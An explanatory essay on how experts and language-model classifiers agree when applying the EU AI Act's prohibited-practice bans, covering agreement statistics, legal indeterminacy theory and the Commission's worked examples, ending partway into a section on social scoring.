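# How consistently experts and language models classify AI uses under legal prohibitions

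## The EU bans and how agreement is measured

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a short list of uses, allows a longer list under strict duties, and imposes few or no duties on most of the rest. Article 5 lists the banned uses, which are called prohibited practices.

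People, and lately software, decide whether a real AI use falls under a ban by comparing a description of what the system does with the wording of Article 5. Two competent people can reach different answers because one has made a mistake, a fact is missing, or the law leaves the case open. How often they disagree matters to any company that wants to automate legal triage, the first sorting of AI uses into those it clears, those it flags and those it sends to a lawyer. Measuring disagreement requires some knowledge of how the Act classifies AI uses and a few statistics that are easy to misread.

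### Tiers and dates

The European Commission's public guide *AI Act* describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Practices with unacceptable risk are prohibited. High-risk systems include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates loan applicants, and their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, such as a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most systems are in the lowest level and face almost no requirements.

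These tiers started at different times. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, while the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibited practices, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for the other, mainly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* records one harmonised standard as of October 2026, with the rest still under development.

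A company that classifies a banned use as "high-risk" will think it has another year to prepare, when it is already breaking the law.

### The steps of classification

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. Article 2 defines the Act's scope. The Act covers providers, meaning those who develop an AI system (or have one developed) and market it or put it into service under their own name, wherever they are based, if they supply the EU. It also covers deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, if they are in the EU or the system's output is used there. It excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems built solely for scientific research. Individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way are exempt from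 deployers' duties. Open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, which contains the bans, or Article 50.

The system must also be an AI system. Article 3 defines one as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers, from its input, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition says a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that never learns after release still counts. Inference is the most important requirement. A spreadsheet that applies rules a clerk typed in does not infer in this sense, so it falls outside the Act even if the result looks much like social scoring.

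Each ban in Article 5 has several conditions, called elements, and a use is prohibited only if it meets all of them. For example, the ban on inferring emotions requires that someone place the system on the market, put it into service for this purpose, or use it. The system must be an AI system that infers the emotions of a natural person in a workplace or an educational institution, and the reason must not be medical or safety-related. Software that reads employees' faces in meetings to rate their enthusiasm meets all of these conditions. If the same software is used on people playing a video game at home, Article 5 does not apply because the use is not in a workplace or an educational institution. The use then falls into the next tier down, high-risk, because emotion recognition is also on the Commission's list of high-risk uses.

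For whatever survives Article 5, Article 6 decides between high-risk and the rest. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 6* contains two routes. On one, the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. On the other, the system's use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as education, employment and credit. The Annex III route has an exit. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which may be the case where it

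- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exit closes again if the system profiles people.

Much of this depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends for it, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence that others will use to classify its product.

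The last tier is the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots and deepfakes and require providers of generative systems to mark output as artificial in a machine-readable format. These duties can apply alongside the high-risk ones, so a chatbot that screens job applicants may be subject to both. A use prohibited under Article 5, by contrast, is banned outright, so the duties in the other tiers are irrelevant. Because some uses can fall into more than one tier, classifications are harder to score with a single number.

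### The ten prohibited practices

In the order in which they began to apply, with the letters of Article 5(1):

- (a) Manipulating people through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.
- (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of distortion and harm.
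- (c) Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context.
- (d) Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.
- (e) Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV.
- (f) Inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.
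- (g) Categorising individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- (h) Real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, outside three narrow exceptions.
- (ba) Generating or manipulating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.
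- (bb) Generating or manipulating child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence.

The Commission's guide lists nine bans because it merges the last two. Some of the terms in this list ("significant harm", "solely") are much less definite than they look.

Breaching a ban carries the highest fine in the Act. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 7% applies once turnover passes €500 million (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The maximum fine for failing to mark AI-generated output is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

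The AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on several parts of the Act, including Article 5 (European Commission, *Article 96*). The Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans began to apply. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the guidelines are non-binding and that Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the words mean. A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. Researchers who want to test how well lawyers or models apply the bans therefore have hardly any official answers to test them against, and must rely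 on the opinions of other lawyers.

### Who classifies in practice

The provider is the first to classify an AI system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* on Mondaq, the provider must assess the intended use before the system reaches the market, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A provider that relies on the exception to Annex III must document its reasoning, register the system, and give the documentation to an authority on request.

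Deployers also have to classify, since Article 5 bans certain uses as well as certain sales. Their answer can differ from the provider's without either being wrong, because the two newest bans set a different test for each. A provider breaches them if the system is intended to produce the forbidden material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaches them only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. In the amendment's twelfth recital, the Parliament and the Council explain that a person who uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful pictures does nothing prohibited, although the provider should never have put that generator on the market. Asking raters "is this system prohibited?" without specifying who is doing what may therefore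 combine two questions.

Lawyers, in-house or external, usually work from a client's description of the AI use. When the Commission published its draft high-risk guidelines, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advised companies to consider reviewing their policies for the "triage and mapping" of AI use cases in *AI Act Update*, a client note from the law firm Skadden. Large companies tend to classify uses through an internal policy, and a lawyer may never look at most of them.

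Public authorities get involved afterwards and can demand documents. Each member state has its own market surveillance authorities, and several may share enforcement of Article 5. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same corporate group, and for AI within the very largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are addressed to providers, deployers and authorities, and their stated aim is uniform application. The recitals of the 2026 amendment refer to the risk of "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

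A compliance checker is a public tool, usually a questionnaire, that tells a user which of the Act's rules apply. A compliance classifier is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a description and assigns a legal category or a compliance score. The EU AI Act Risk Classifier, an anonymous public tool, is at the simple end of this range. Its *Methodology* page describes how it checks Articles 5, 6 and 50 in turn and returns "prohibited" if the user ticks any Article 5 flag. The user has to decide whether a flag applies, which is the hard part. The page gives 2 February 2025 as the start date for Article 5, which is correct for eight of the ten bans.

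These classifiers also have different information, and some of their disagreement will come from that alone. The provider knows the system's design, the deployer knows the setting, and the software has only what somebody typed into it.

### Two lawyers and a hundred uses

In a made-up example, two lawyers review the same 100 AI uses and mark each one "prohibited" or "cleared", where "cleared" means only that no ban applies. They agree that 4 uses are prohibited and 88 are cleared. Each lawyer also marks 4 uses prohibited that the other clears.

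| | Second lawyer: prohibited | Second lawyer: cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: prohibited | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First lawyer: cleared | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of uses on which the two verdicts match:

$$p_o = \frac{4 + 88}{100} = 0.92$$

Ninety-two per cent sounds like a profession that knows its business. But both lawyers clear nearly everything, and two people who clear nearly everything will match most of the time even if they never read the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each lawyer kept the same overall rates but handed out the verdicts at random:

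$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of uses that the first and the second lawyer put in category $k$. Each lawyer bans 8% and clears 92%, so

$$p_e = 0.08 \times 0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.92 = 0.853, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.46$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two lawyers had a kappa of a little under 0.5.

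A plainer measure is agreement on the positive class, which leaves out the 88 easy cases. With $a$ for the uses both lawyers ban, and $b$ and $c$ for those that only one of them bans,

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = \frac{8}{16} = 50\%$$

The two lawyers issued 16 "prohibited" verdicts in total, and in half of these cases the other lawyer gave the same verdict. Agreement is lower when counted by use: of the 12 uses that at least one lawyer judged prohibited, they agreed on 4. The 92% overall agreement rate is therefore irrelevant to a company whose product is one of those 12.

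How little raw agreement reveals when a category is rare becomes clear if it stays at 92% while everything else moves:

| Case | Both ban | Only one bans | Both clear | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two lawyers above | 4 | 8 | 88 | 92% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Bans as common as clearances | 46 | 8 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 92% |
| Second reviewer clears everything | 0 | 8 | 92 | 92% | 0.00 | 0% |

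In the bottom row, a program that prints "cleared" for every input agrees with a careful lawyer 92 times in 100, so a vendor's high accuracy figure doesn't by itself show that its product can identify prohibited uses.

Kappa also has a problem with rare categories, because its value depends on how common the category is in the sample, even if the rater's behaviour does not change. For example, a compliance classifier might catch 90% of the uses a reference lawyer bans and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. On a test set where half the uses are banned, its kappa is 0.80 and 90% of its flags are right. On a set where 8% are banned, its kappa is 0.54 and only 44% of its flags are right. Raw agreement is 90% both times. Researchers have a good reason to load their test sets with suspicious cases, since a random sample would contain few bans to study. At the rates in the example, they would need over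 400 random uses to collect 50 that at least one lawyer would ban. But the resulting kappa does not carry over to a company's real inventory, where bans are rare.

The small counts also make kappa imprecise. The usual approximate standard error for the kappa of 0.46 is about 0.18, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. If each lawyer had banned one more of the uses that the other banned, kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.63. If both had cleared all 100 uses, expected agreement would be 1 and kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The four counts in the first table are more informative than any coefficient computed from them, and a study that reports only the coefficient is hard to check.

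### More categories and more raters

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which makes sense if the categories have an order, as scores from 1 to 5 do:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of uses that the first rater puts in category $i$ and the second in category $j$, and $e_{ij} = p_i q_j$ is the share expected by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for each pair of categories, and it is zero when the raters agree. Linear weights use the distance $|i-j|$, and quadratic weights use its square, which penalizes distant disagreements much more heavily. With two categories, weighted and plain kappa are identical.

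Weighted kappa can make agreement about the Act's bans look stronger than it is. Suppose the same two lawyers sort the uses into minimal risk, high-risk and prohibited. Of the 88 uses that neither lawyer banned, both call 18 high-risk and 70 minimal risk. Kappa then depends on how the lawyer who did not ban each of the 8 disputed uses classified it. If the answer is always high-risk, plain kappa is 0.82, linear weighted kappa is 0.86 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.90. If the answer is always minimal risk, the three figures are 0.81, 0.70 and 0.58. The lawyers' agreement about the bans is 50% in both cases.

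Adding an easier tier raised unweighted kappa from 0.46 to above 0.8, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 depending on the weights. Much of the published evidence on AI Act classification concerns the high-risk tier or compliance with high-risk duties, and a high coefficient there does not rule out poor agreement on Article 5. Giving partial credit for confusing the adjacent high-risk and prohibited tiers is also legally doubtful, because a high-risk product needs documentation and testing, while a prohibited one must be taken off the market.

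Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Panels of experts usually have more, and not every expert scores every case. Krippendorff's alpha copes with both, and with ordered or numerical scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the average difference between verdicts on the same use. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, the average difference between any two verdicts drawn from the whole pool. Written out for a use $u$ that received $m_u$ verdicts, with $n$ verdicts in all and every use rated at least twice,

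$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j \in u} \delta(v_i, v_j), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \delta(v_i, v_j)$$

The function $\delta$ measures how far apart two verdicts are. For yes-or-no verdicts it is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise; for numerical scores it is the squared difference. The example has 200 verdicts, 16 "prohibited" and 184 "cleared". $D_o$ is 0.08, $D_e$ is $2 \times 16 \times 184 / (200 \times 199) = 0.148$, and alpha is 0.46, the same as kappa to two decimals. Alpha and kappa diverge when raters differ in how often they use a category, or when samples are small.

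Papers often describe these numbers in words. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended relying on data with an alpha above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions that don't account for how rare the category is or how serious a mistake would be, and "moderate" agreement is not very reassuring when fines can reach 7% of turnover.

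None of the coefficients measures whether raters agree on their reasons. Two lawyers may both clear an emotion-recognition tool, one because it is not used in a workplace and the other because its purpose is safety, and they are counted as agreeing. They could still disagree if the same tool were used in a workplace. Asking raters for a verdict on each element of the prohibition would reveal this difference, but it would take much more work.

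### What a median expert label hides

Researchers need a reference answer for each case to test a compliance classifier. Since there are few official decisions, they often use the median expert label, which is the middle one of several experts' scores. This is sensible because one outlying score cannot shift the median far, and the model gets a single target for each case.

Reducing the experts' answers to a single label also hides how much they disagreed. Five experts who score a system's compliance 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 produce a median of 4, and so do five who give it 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. With an even number of experts, the median can be a score nobody gave, as when 1, 1, 5 and 5 produce a 3. On a yes-or-no question about a ban, a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. A model that agrees with the two is then marked wrong, even if they had the better argument.

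Disagreement among experts affects how to read a model's score. If five lawyers are unanimous on 88 of 100 uses and split three to two on the other 12, a lawyer picked at random from the panel matches the majority label on all of the 88 and, on average, 60% of the 12, which is about 95% overall. A classifier with 95% accuracy therefore does as well as the typical panel member, while one with 100% accuracy also matches the majority in every close vote. Neither score is evidence of what the law requires in those 12 cases. The majority labels alone don't show which cases were close, so researchers need to publish each lawyer's scores as well.

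## Error, missing facts and unsettled law

Two lawyers may classify the same AI use differently for any of four reasons. One may have made an error, giving an answer that the law and the known facts rule out. The description may omit a fact that the answer depends on. The lawyers may agree about the law and the facts but differ in caution, so that one marks "prohibited" when there is a slight risk of a breach and the other only when a breach is likely. Or the law may not settle the case, so that competent lawyers who know all the facts can defend either answer.

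A company can deal with errors through training, missing facts through a better intake form, and differences in caution through a written policy. It can't deal with unsettled law in these ways, and legal philosophers disagree about how often the law is unsettled, or whether it ever is.

### Whether every case has a right answer

The usual starting point is an example from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate, but that new things turn up that share only some features with those instances. He called the settled cases the core and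 the debatable ones the penumbra. In the penumbra nobody can deduce the answer from the rule, so whoever classifies the case makes a decision that is "not dictated to him". Hart later called this feature of rules their "open texture". *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language* (Bix, 1991) recounts that he thought it an advantage, because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in situations its drafters could not foresee.

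The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with the example of residents who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the rule forbids the memorial. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller took Hart to be claiming that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's core. The truck is a good objection to that claim, but a much weaker one to the idea that rules have a core at all, since someone who drives a car through the park as a shortcut breaks the rule on any view of its purpose. Matching the words in the description of an AI use to the words of a ban is therefore unsafe, even where the match looks perfect.

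Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, denied that doubts like these leave the law without an answer. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid and two men, Tom and Tim, who sign a contract on a Sunday. The public is divided on whether that is sacrilegious, and hardly any legislator had thought about it. Dworkin argued that the contract may still be either valid or invalid, and that lawyers treat these as the only options, just as they treat a defendant as guilty or not guilty. People can likewise be unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower without concluding that the question has no true answer.

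On Dworkin's theory, a legal answer is right if it follows from the best justification of the settled law. He judged a justification by how much of that law it fits and how good it is as political morality. Two justifications could tie, but he expected ties in a modern legal system to be "so rare as to be exotic". He also didn't think vague wording was a problem in itself, because lawyers have rules for handling it. For example, a court could treat every contract as not sacrilegious unless it clearly is.

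If Dworkin is right, then when two fully informed lawyers disagree about Article 5, one of them is almost always wrong. He allowed that two answers are more likely to fit the law equally well in an immature system with few settled rules, and Article 5 has been in force for less than two years with almost no official decisions. A follower of Dworkin would answer that Article 5 is part of EU law, which has decades of case law on privacy and discrimination. It is unclear how much that case law helps with a term like "significant harm".

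The best reply to Dworkin is in Timothy Endicott's *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), which builds on an objection by Joseph Raz. Endicott pointed out that "clearly sacrilegious" is vague too. No sharp line separates the clear cases from the borderline ones, so a rule about clear cases has borderline cases of its own.

Endicott illustrated the problem with a British statute that lets the police stop a rave if the music is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. He imagined a million organisers in court, each of whom had put on the same concert as the one before, but imperceptibly quieter. The first concert caused serious distress across Shropshire, and the last was audible only to its organiser. The judge has to convict or acquit each of them, so at some point the judge convicts one organiser and acquits the next for materially the same conduct. Dworkin's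 ideal judge is supposed to decide on principle, but no principle justifies treating those two differently. One could build the same series for the AI Act's ban on manipulation, starting with a system that ruins its users financially and reducing the loss by a few cents at a time.

Endicott's opponents have two replies. One is that the law has resources besides a rule's wording, such as the rule's purpose or the practice of reading criminal statutes strictly. Hart came to accept that it often does, but Endicott answered that these resources are usually vague as well. The stronger reply is the epistemic theory of vagueness. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defends it, holds that the sharp line exists but nobody can know where it is. There would then be a quietest rave, and if two lawyers disagreed about it, one would be mistaken, though they could not find out which through any amount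 of research. Endicott rejected the theory but acknowledged that his conclusion depends on its being false. His argument also proves only that some cases in a long series are indeterminate. He was more tentative about whether such cases are common, and the rave example does not help estimate how many of a company's real AI uses fall near the line.

Triage does not require settling this dispute. Endicott calls the law practically indeterminate where a competent lawyer who has all the facts still can't tell what follows from them. Dworkin and Williamson could both accept that such cases occur, but they would add that one of the disagreeing lawyers is still wrong. That claim matters a lot to anyone estimating an error rate from a disagreement rate.

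### What a rate of disagreement reveals

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) defines how these three quantities are related in judges' decisions. Inconsistency is the probability that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require a unique result. Error is the share in which the decision conflicts with the result the law requires. Researchers can observe inconsistency if several people judge the same cases. They can't observe indeterminacy or error, but the level of inconsistency limits how high or low each can be.

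The simplest limit takes two raters, a yes-or-no question and the assumption that every case has one right answer. Let $d$ be the share of cases on which the raters disagree and $s$ the share on which both are wrong. On each disputed case exactly one of them is wrong. On each case in $s$ there are two mistakes. The error rates of the two raters, $e_1$ and $e_2$, therefore satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2s, \qquad \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} = \frac{d}{2} + s \;\geq\; \frac{d}{2}$$

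The two lawyers in the earlier example disagreed on 8 of 100 uses, so they made at least 8 mistakes in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 4%. With more than two categories, both raters can be wrong on a disputed case, so the equation no longer holds, though the average error rate is still at least $d/2$.

The 4% minimum is an average, so one lawyer may have made all 8 errors. The errors may also matter more than 4% suggests. Assuming the lawyers are right wherever they agree, each lawyer missed a third of the 12 prohibited uses if all 8 disputed uses are in fact prohibited, and half of each lawyer's "prohibited" verdicts are wrong if none of the 8 is.

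Shared mistakes don't show up in the disagreement rate, because the raters agree when they make them. With 8% disagreement, the share of cases that both raters get wrong, $s$, could be anything from 0 to 92%, which puts the average error anywhere from 4% to 96%. Fischman described a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins and gets every case right, inconsistency rises and error falls. A company that gives all its reviewers the same memo should expect more agreement whether or not the memo is correct.

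Lawyers can all classify an AI use the same way and still be wrong, because the Court of Justice can reject their answer. Some legal theorists hold that judges, by contrast, can't all be mistaken about a case, because the answer nearly all of them agree on is the law.

The calculation changes again if some cases have no single right answer. Two lawyers can disagree about an indeterminate case without either making an error. If a share $u$ of the cases is indeterminate, the raters must still disagree on at least $d - u$ of the others, so

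$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \;\geq\; \max\left(0, \frac{d-u}{2}\right)$$

If half of the 8 disputed uses are indeterminate and all other uses are determinate, the minimum error rate falls to 2%. If all 8 are indeterminate, the minimum is zero and the disagreement is not evidence of error. Dworkin's followers would put $u$ close to zero, unlike Endicott's.

Larger panels give a tighter lower bound on the error rate. The earlier panel of five lawyers was unanimous on 88 uses and split three to two on 12. If each split use has a right answer, at least two of the five lawyers are wrong on it, which makes at least 24 wrong verdicts in 500, or 4.8%. The error rate is this low only if the majority is right on every use. Researchers often score lawyers against their own majority, which gives the lowest error rate the votes allow.

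Fischman's own problem was harder, because a court normally assigns each case to one judge. Researchers can then see how often each judge decides one way, but not how two judges would decide the same case. In the US Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. Because they voted on the same cases, Fischman could look up the true figure, which was 41%. In the example with 100 AI uses, both lawyers ban 8%, so comparing their rates would show no difference and imply a minimum error of zero, although they disagree on 8 uses. Likewise, if a vendor reports that its software flags the same share of uses as human lawyers, readers learn almost nothing about whether it flags the same ones.

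Grant rates that differ widely are more informative. Fischman used a hypothetical court of seven judges who grant claims in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. If every case has one right answer, error is lowest if the correct grant rate is the median judge's, 30%. The seven rates differ from 30% by an average of 12.9 points, so at least 12.9% of decisions are wrong. If the judges make no errors, at least half the cases must be indeterminate, because the strictest and most generous judges are 50 points apart.

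He then applied the method to real data, 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York Immigration Court in 2003. One judge granted 89% of claims and another 2%. In the conference draft of the article, the results were as follows:

| Share of cases assumed indeterminate | Minimum share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 84% or more | 0% |

The data rule out values below these minimums but can't show how far above them the true values are. Choosing a single number requires an assumption about how determinate asylum law is. The law journal article *Empirical Doctrine* goes further and argues that no imaginable empirical method could measure the determinacy of legal doctrine. Asylum judges also decide whether to believe the applicant, so Fischman's "error" and "indeterminacy" cover doubts about facts as well as law.

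Asylum is an unusually discretionary field, and the 20% doesn't directly measure how consistently people classify AI uses. It isn't an isolated result, though. A later working paper, *Judicial Errors*, estimated that judges would disagree on at least 17% of Canadian refugee appeals, where the average approval rate was only 14%. If each appeal has one right answer, at least 8.5% of the decisions were wrong.

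### Tests for the four sources

Since rates alone cannot separate the four sources of disagreement, researchers have to intervene and see whether the disagreement survives.

| Source | What to do | What happens if this was the source |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Point out the provision or fact that a lawyer overlooked | The lawyer withdraws the answer or the reason for it |
| Missing fact | Supply the fact, or ask for a verdict under each possible version of it | The lawyers agree under every version |
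| Different caution | State one standard for everybody, or ask for a probability instead of a verdict | The verdicts converge, or the probabilities turn out to be close already |
| Unsettled law | Do all of the above, then let the lawyers exchange arguments | Both answers survive, and each side accepts that the other's is defensible |

Researchers can attribute disagreement to unsettled law only after ruling out error and missing facts. A study that skips the intake questions will count missing facts as legal uncertainty.

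Votes alone can sometimes show whether lawyers disagree only because some are more cautious than others. In the usual model of judging, as the economist Norris describes it, every judge sees the true strength of a claim and approves it if it exceeds the judge's personal threshold. Norris adds that judges see the strength with some error, and that the size of this error is separate from leniency. If two lawyers differed only in their thresholds, the stricter one would ban everything the other bans and some further uses. In the earlier example, each lawyer banned 4 uses that the other cleared, so different thresholds can't be the only source of their disagreement.

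Whether a lawyer corrects an answer is a reliable test of error only when the mistake is plain enough for the lawyer to concede it. A stubborn lawyer may keep a wrong answer, and a junior one may give up a good answer because a partner disagrees. Fischman similarly notes that norms of consensus may strongly influence the votes of appeal judges, who deliberate together. Lawyers in a study should therefore write down their reasons before they talk and vote separately afterwards.

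It makes more sense for the final question to ask whether a competent colleague could defend the opposite answer than whether the law is indeterminate. Dworkin predicted that it would be rare for many lawyers to agree that neither side has the better case, even where they disagree about which side has it. Asking them about indeterminacy would therefore find few indeterminate cases. Dworkin also thought that people who argue about such questions can usually recognise when their opponents have genuine reasons.

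Even this does not prove that a case has no right answer. Dworkin would say that one side is wrong, even though no one can show it. Whether a right answer exists hardly matters for triage, because no reviewer, human or automated, could have given an answer that the others would have to accept.

### Four lawyers and a bus company

Suppose a bus company uses software to analyse its drivers' faces and voices during their shifts and give each driver a daily irritability score. The company says the purpose is road safety. Four lawyers have to decide whether this breaches the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace. Two of them, Anna and Bruno, think it doesn't, but Clara and Dirk think it does.

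Anna cleared the use because the drivers had signed consent forms. This was an error because, unlike the newer ban on intimate images, this ban has no exception for consent, only for medical and safety reasons. Anna accepted the correction but still cleared the use, now because of its safety purpose, so the vote stayed at two against two. Her original reasoning was wrong whether or not her verdict was, and counting verdicts would not have revealed the error. Fischman separates errors of justification from errors of result for this reason.

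Bruno and Clara had filled a gap in the description differently. Bruno assumed that a high score triggers an alert telling the driver to take a break, while Clara assumed that managers use the scores in appraisals. Asked about both versions, they agree that the alert would be lawful and the appraisals would not. If the company had confirmed either version, their disagreement would have ended. But the company answers that there are no alerts and that managers never see the scores. Instead, the ten drivers with the highest scores each month have to take a course in calm driving.

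Dirk puts the chance of a breach at 30%, but he marks anything above 10% as prohibited because the fines are high. When the company asks all four to write "prohibited" only if they think a breach is more likely than not, he changes his verdict to cleared.

Clara is now the only one who considers the use prohibited, and the remaining question is whether a course that may prevent an accident months later counts as a safety reason. Bruno argues that the exception doesn't require immediate danger and that angry bus drivers are dangerous. Clara replies that lawyers should read an exception to a ban narrowly, since on Bruno's reading almost any employer could justify tracking its workers' moods. Anna finds this persuasive and switches to prohibited, while Dirk stays with Bruno. All four accept that a competent colleague could defend the other answer.

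The lawyers are again split two against two, but Anna and Dirk have switched sides and the disagreement is now about something else. The first split came from an error, a missing fact and a difference in caution, whereas the case is now indeterminate. The company can still avoid the question by dropping the course and giving drivers an immediate alert, a use that both Bruno and Clara would clear.

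## Which banned uses the legal text leaves unclear

The bus company's lawyers had trouble interpreting the phrase "safety reasons", and most of the bans in Article 5 contain at least one similarly unclear phrase. The European Commission tried to narrow these phrases in its 135-page guidelines of 2025, which include many worked examples of the bans. These examples are the nearest thing to official answers, although the Commission calls them "merely indicative". Legal analysis of this kind can show where competent lawyers could disagree, but not how often they do.

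### Manipulation

Two elements of the ban on manipulation are hard to define precisely. The system's techniques must have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

A technique materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decide something they otherwise would not have. The Commission's test comes from consumer law and is based on how a practice would affect an average person. The Commission also lets authorities look at particular individuals instead if the average effect is hard to assess, for example because the manipulation is personalised. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a shopping assistant that sways only users with a gambling problem would hardly affect the average user but could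 seriously harm some of the others.

The Act doesn't define "significant harm" either. The Commission suggests weighing the harm's severity, context, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Bruises normally fall below the threshold, and serious damage to health is above it. The Commission doesn't say how much weight each factor should get, so two lawyers can agree on each one and still disagree about whether the harm is significant.

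The Commission's examples of banned uses include a well-being chatbot that gets users to exercise without rest or water until some suffer heart attacks. The ban applies if the provider took no suitable steps to prevent this, even if it never intended the harm. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts.

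It is unclear when a companion app is prohibited. The Commission's examples of psychological harm include an app that imitates human emotions, makes users dependent on it and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Its examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include a companion designed to seem human so that users engage with it more, provided that it doesn't create unhealthy attachment. A popular app will probably have some users who become dependent and others who don't, and the Commission doesn't explain how many must be dependent before the app is prohibited.

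### Social scoring and crime prediction

Whether social scoring is banned depends mostly on the treatment that the score leads to. The Commission tells assessors deciding whether that treatment is disproportionate to the person's behaviour to consider, among other things, "general ethical considerations and principles for fairness and social justice". Lawyers with different politics can apply those principles in good faith and reach different conclusions.

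Some examples are clear. A city may not withdraw benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late. An insurer may raise a driver's premium if car records show speeding and the increase is proportionate to the risk.

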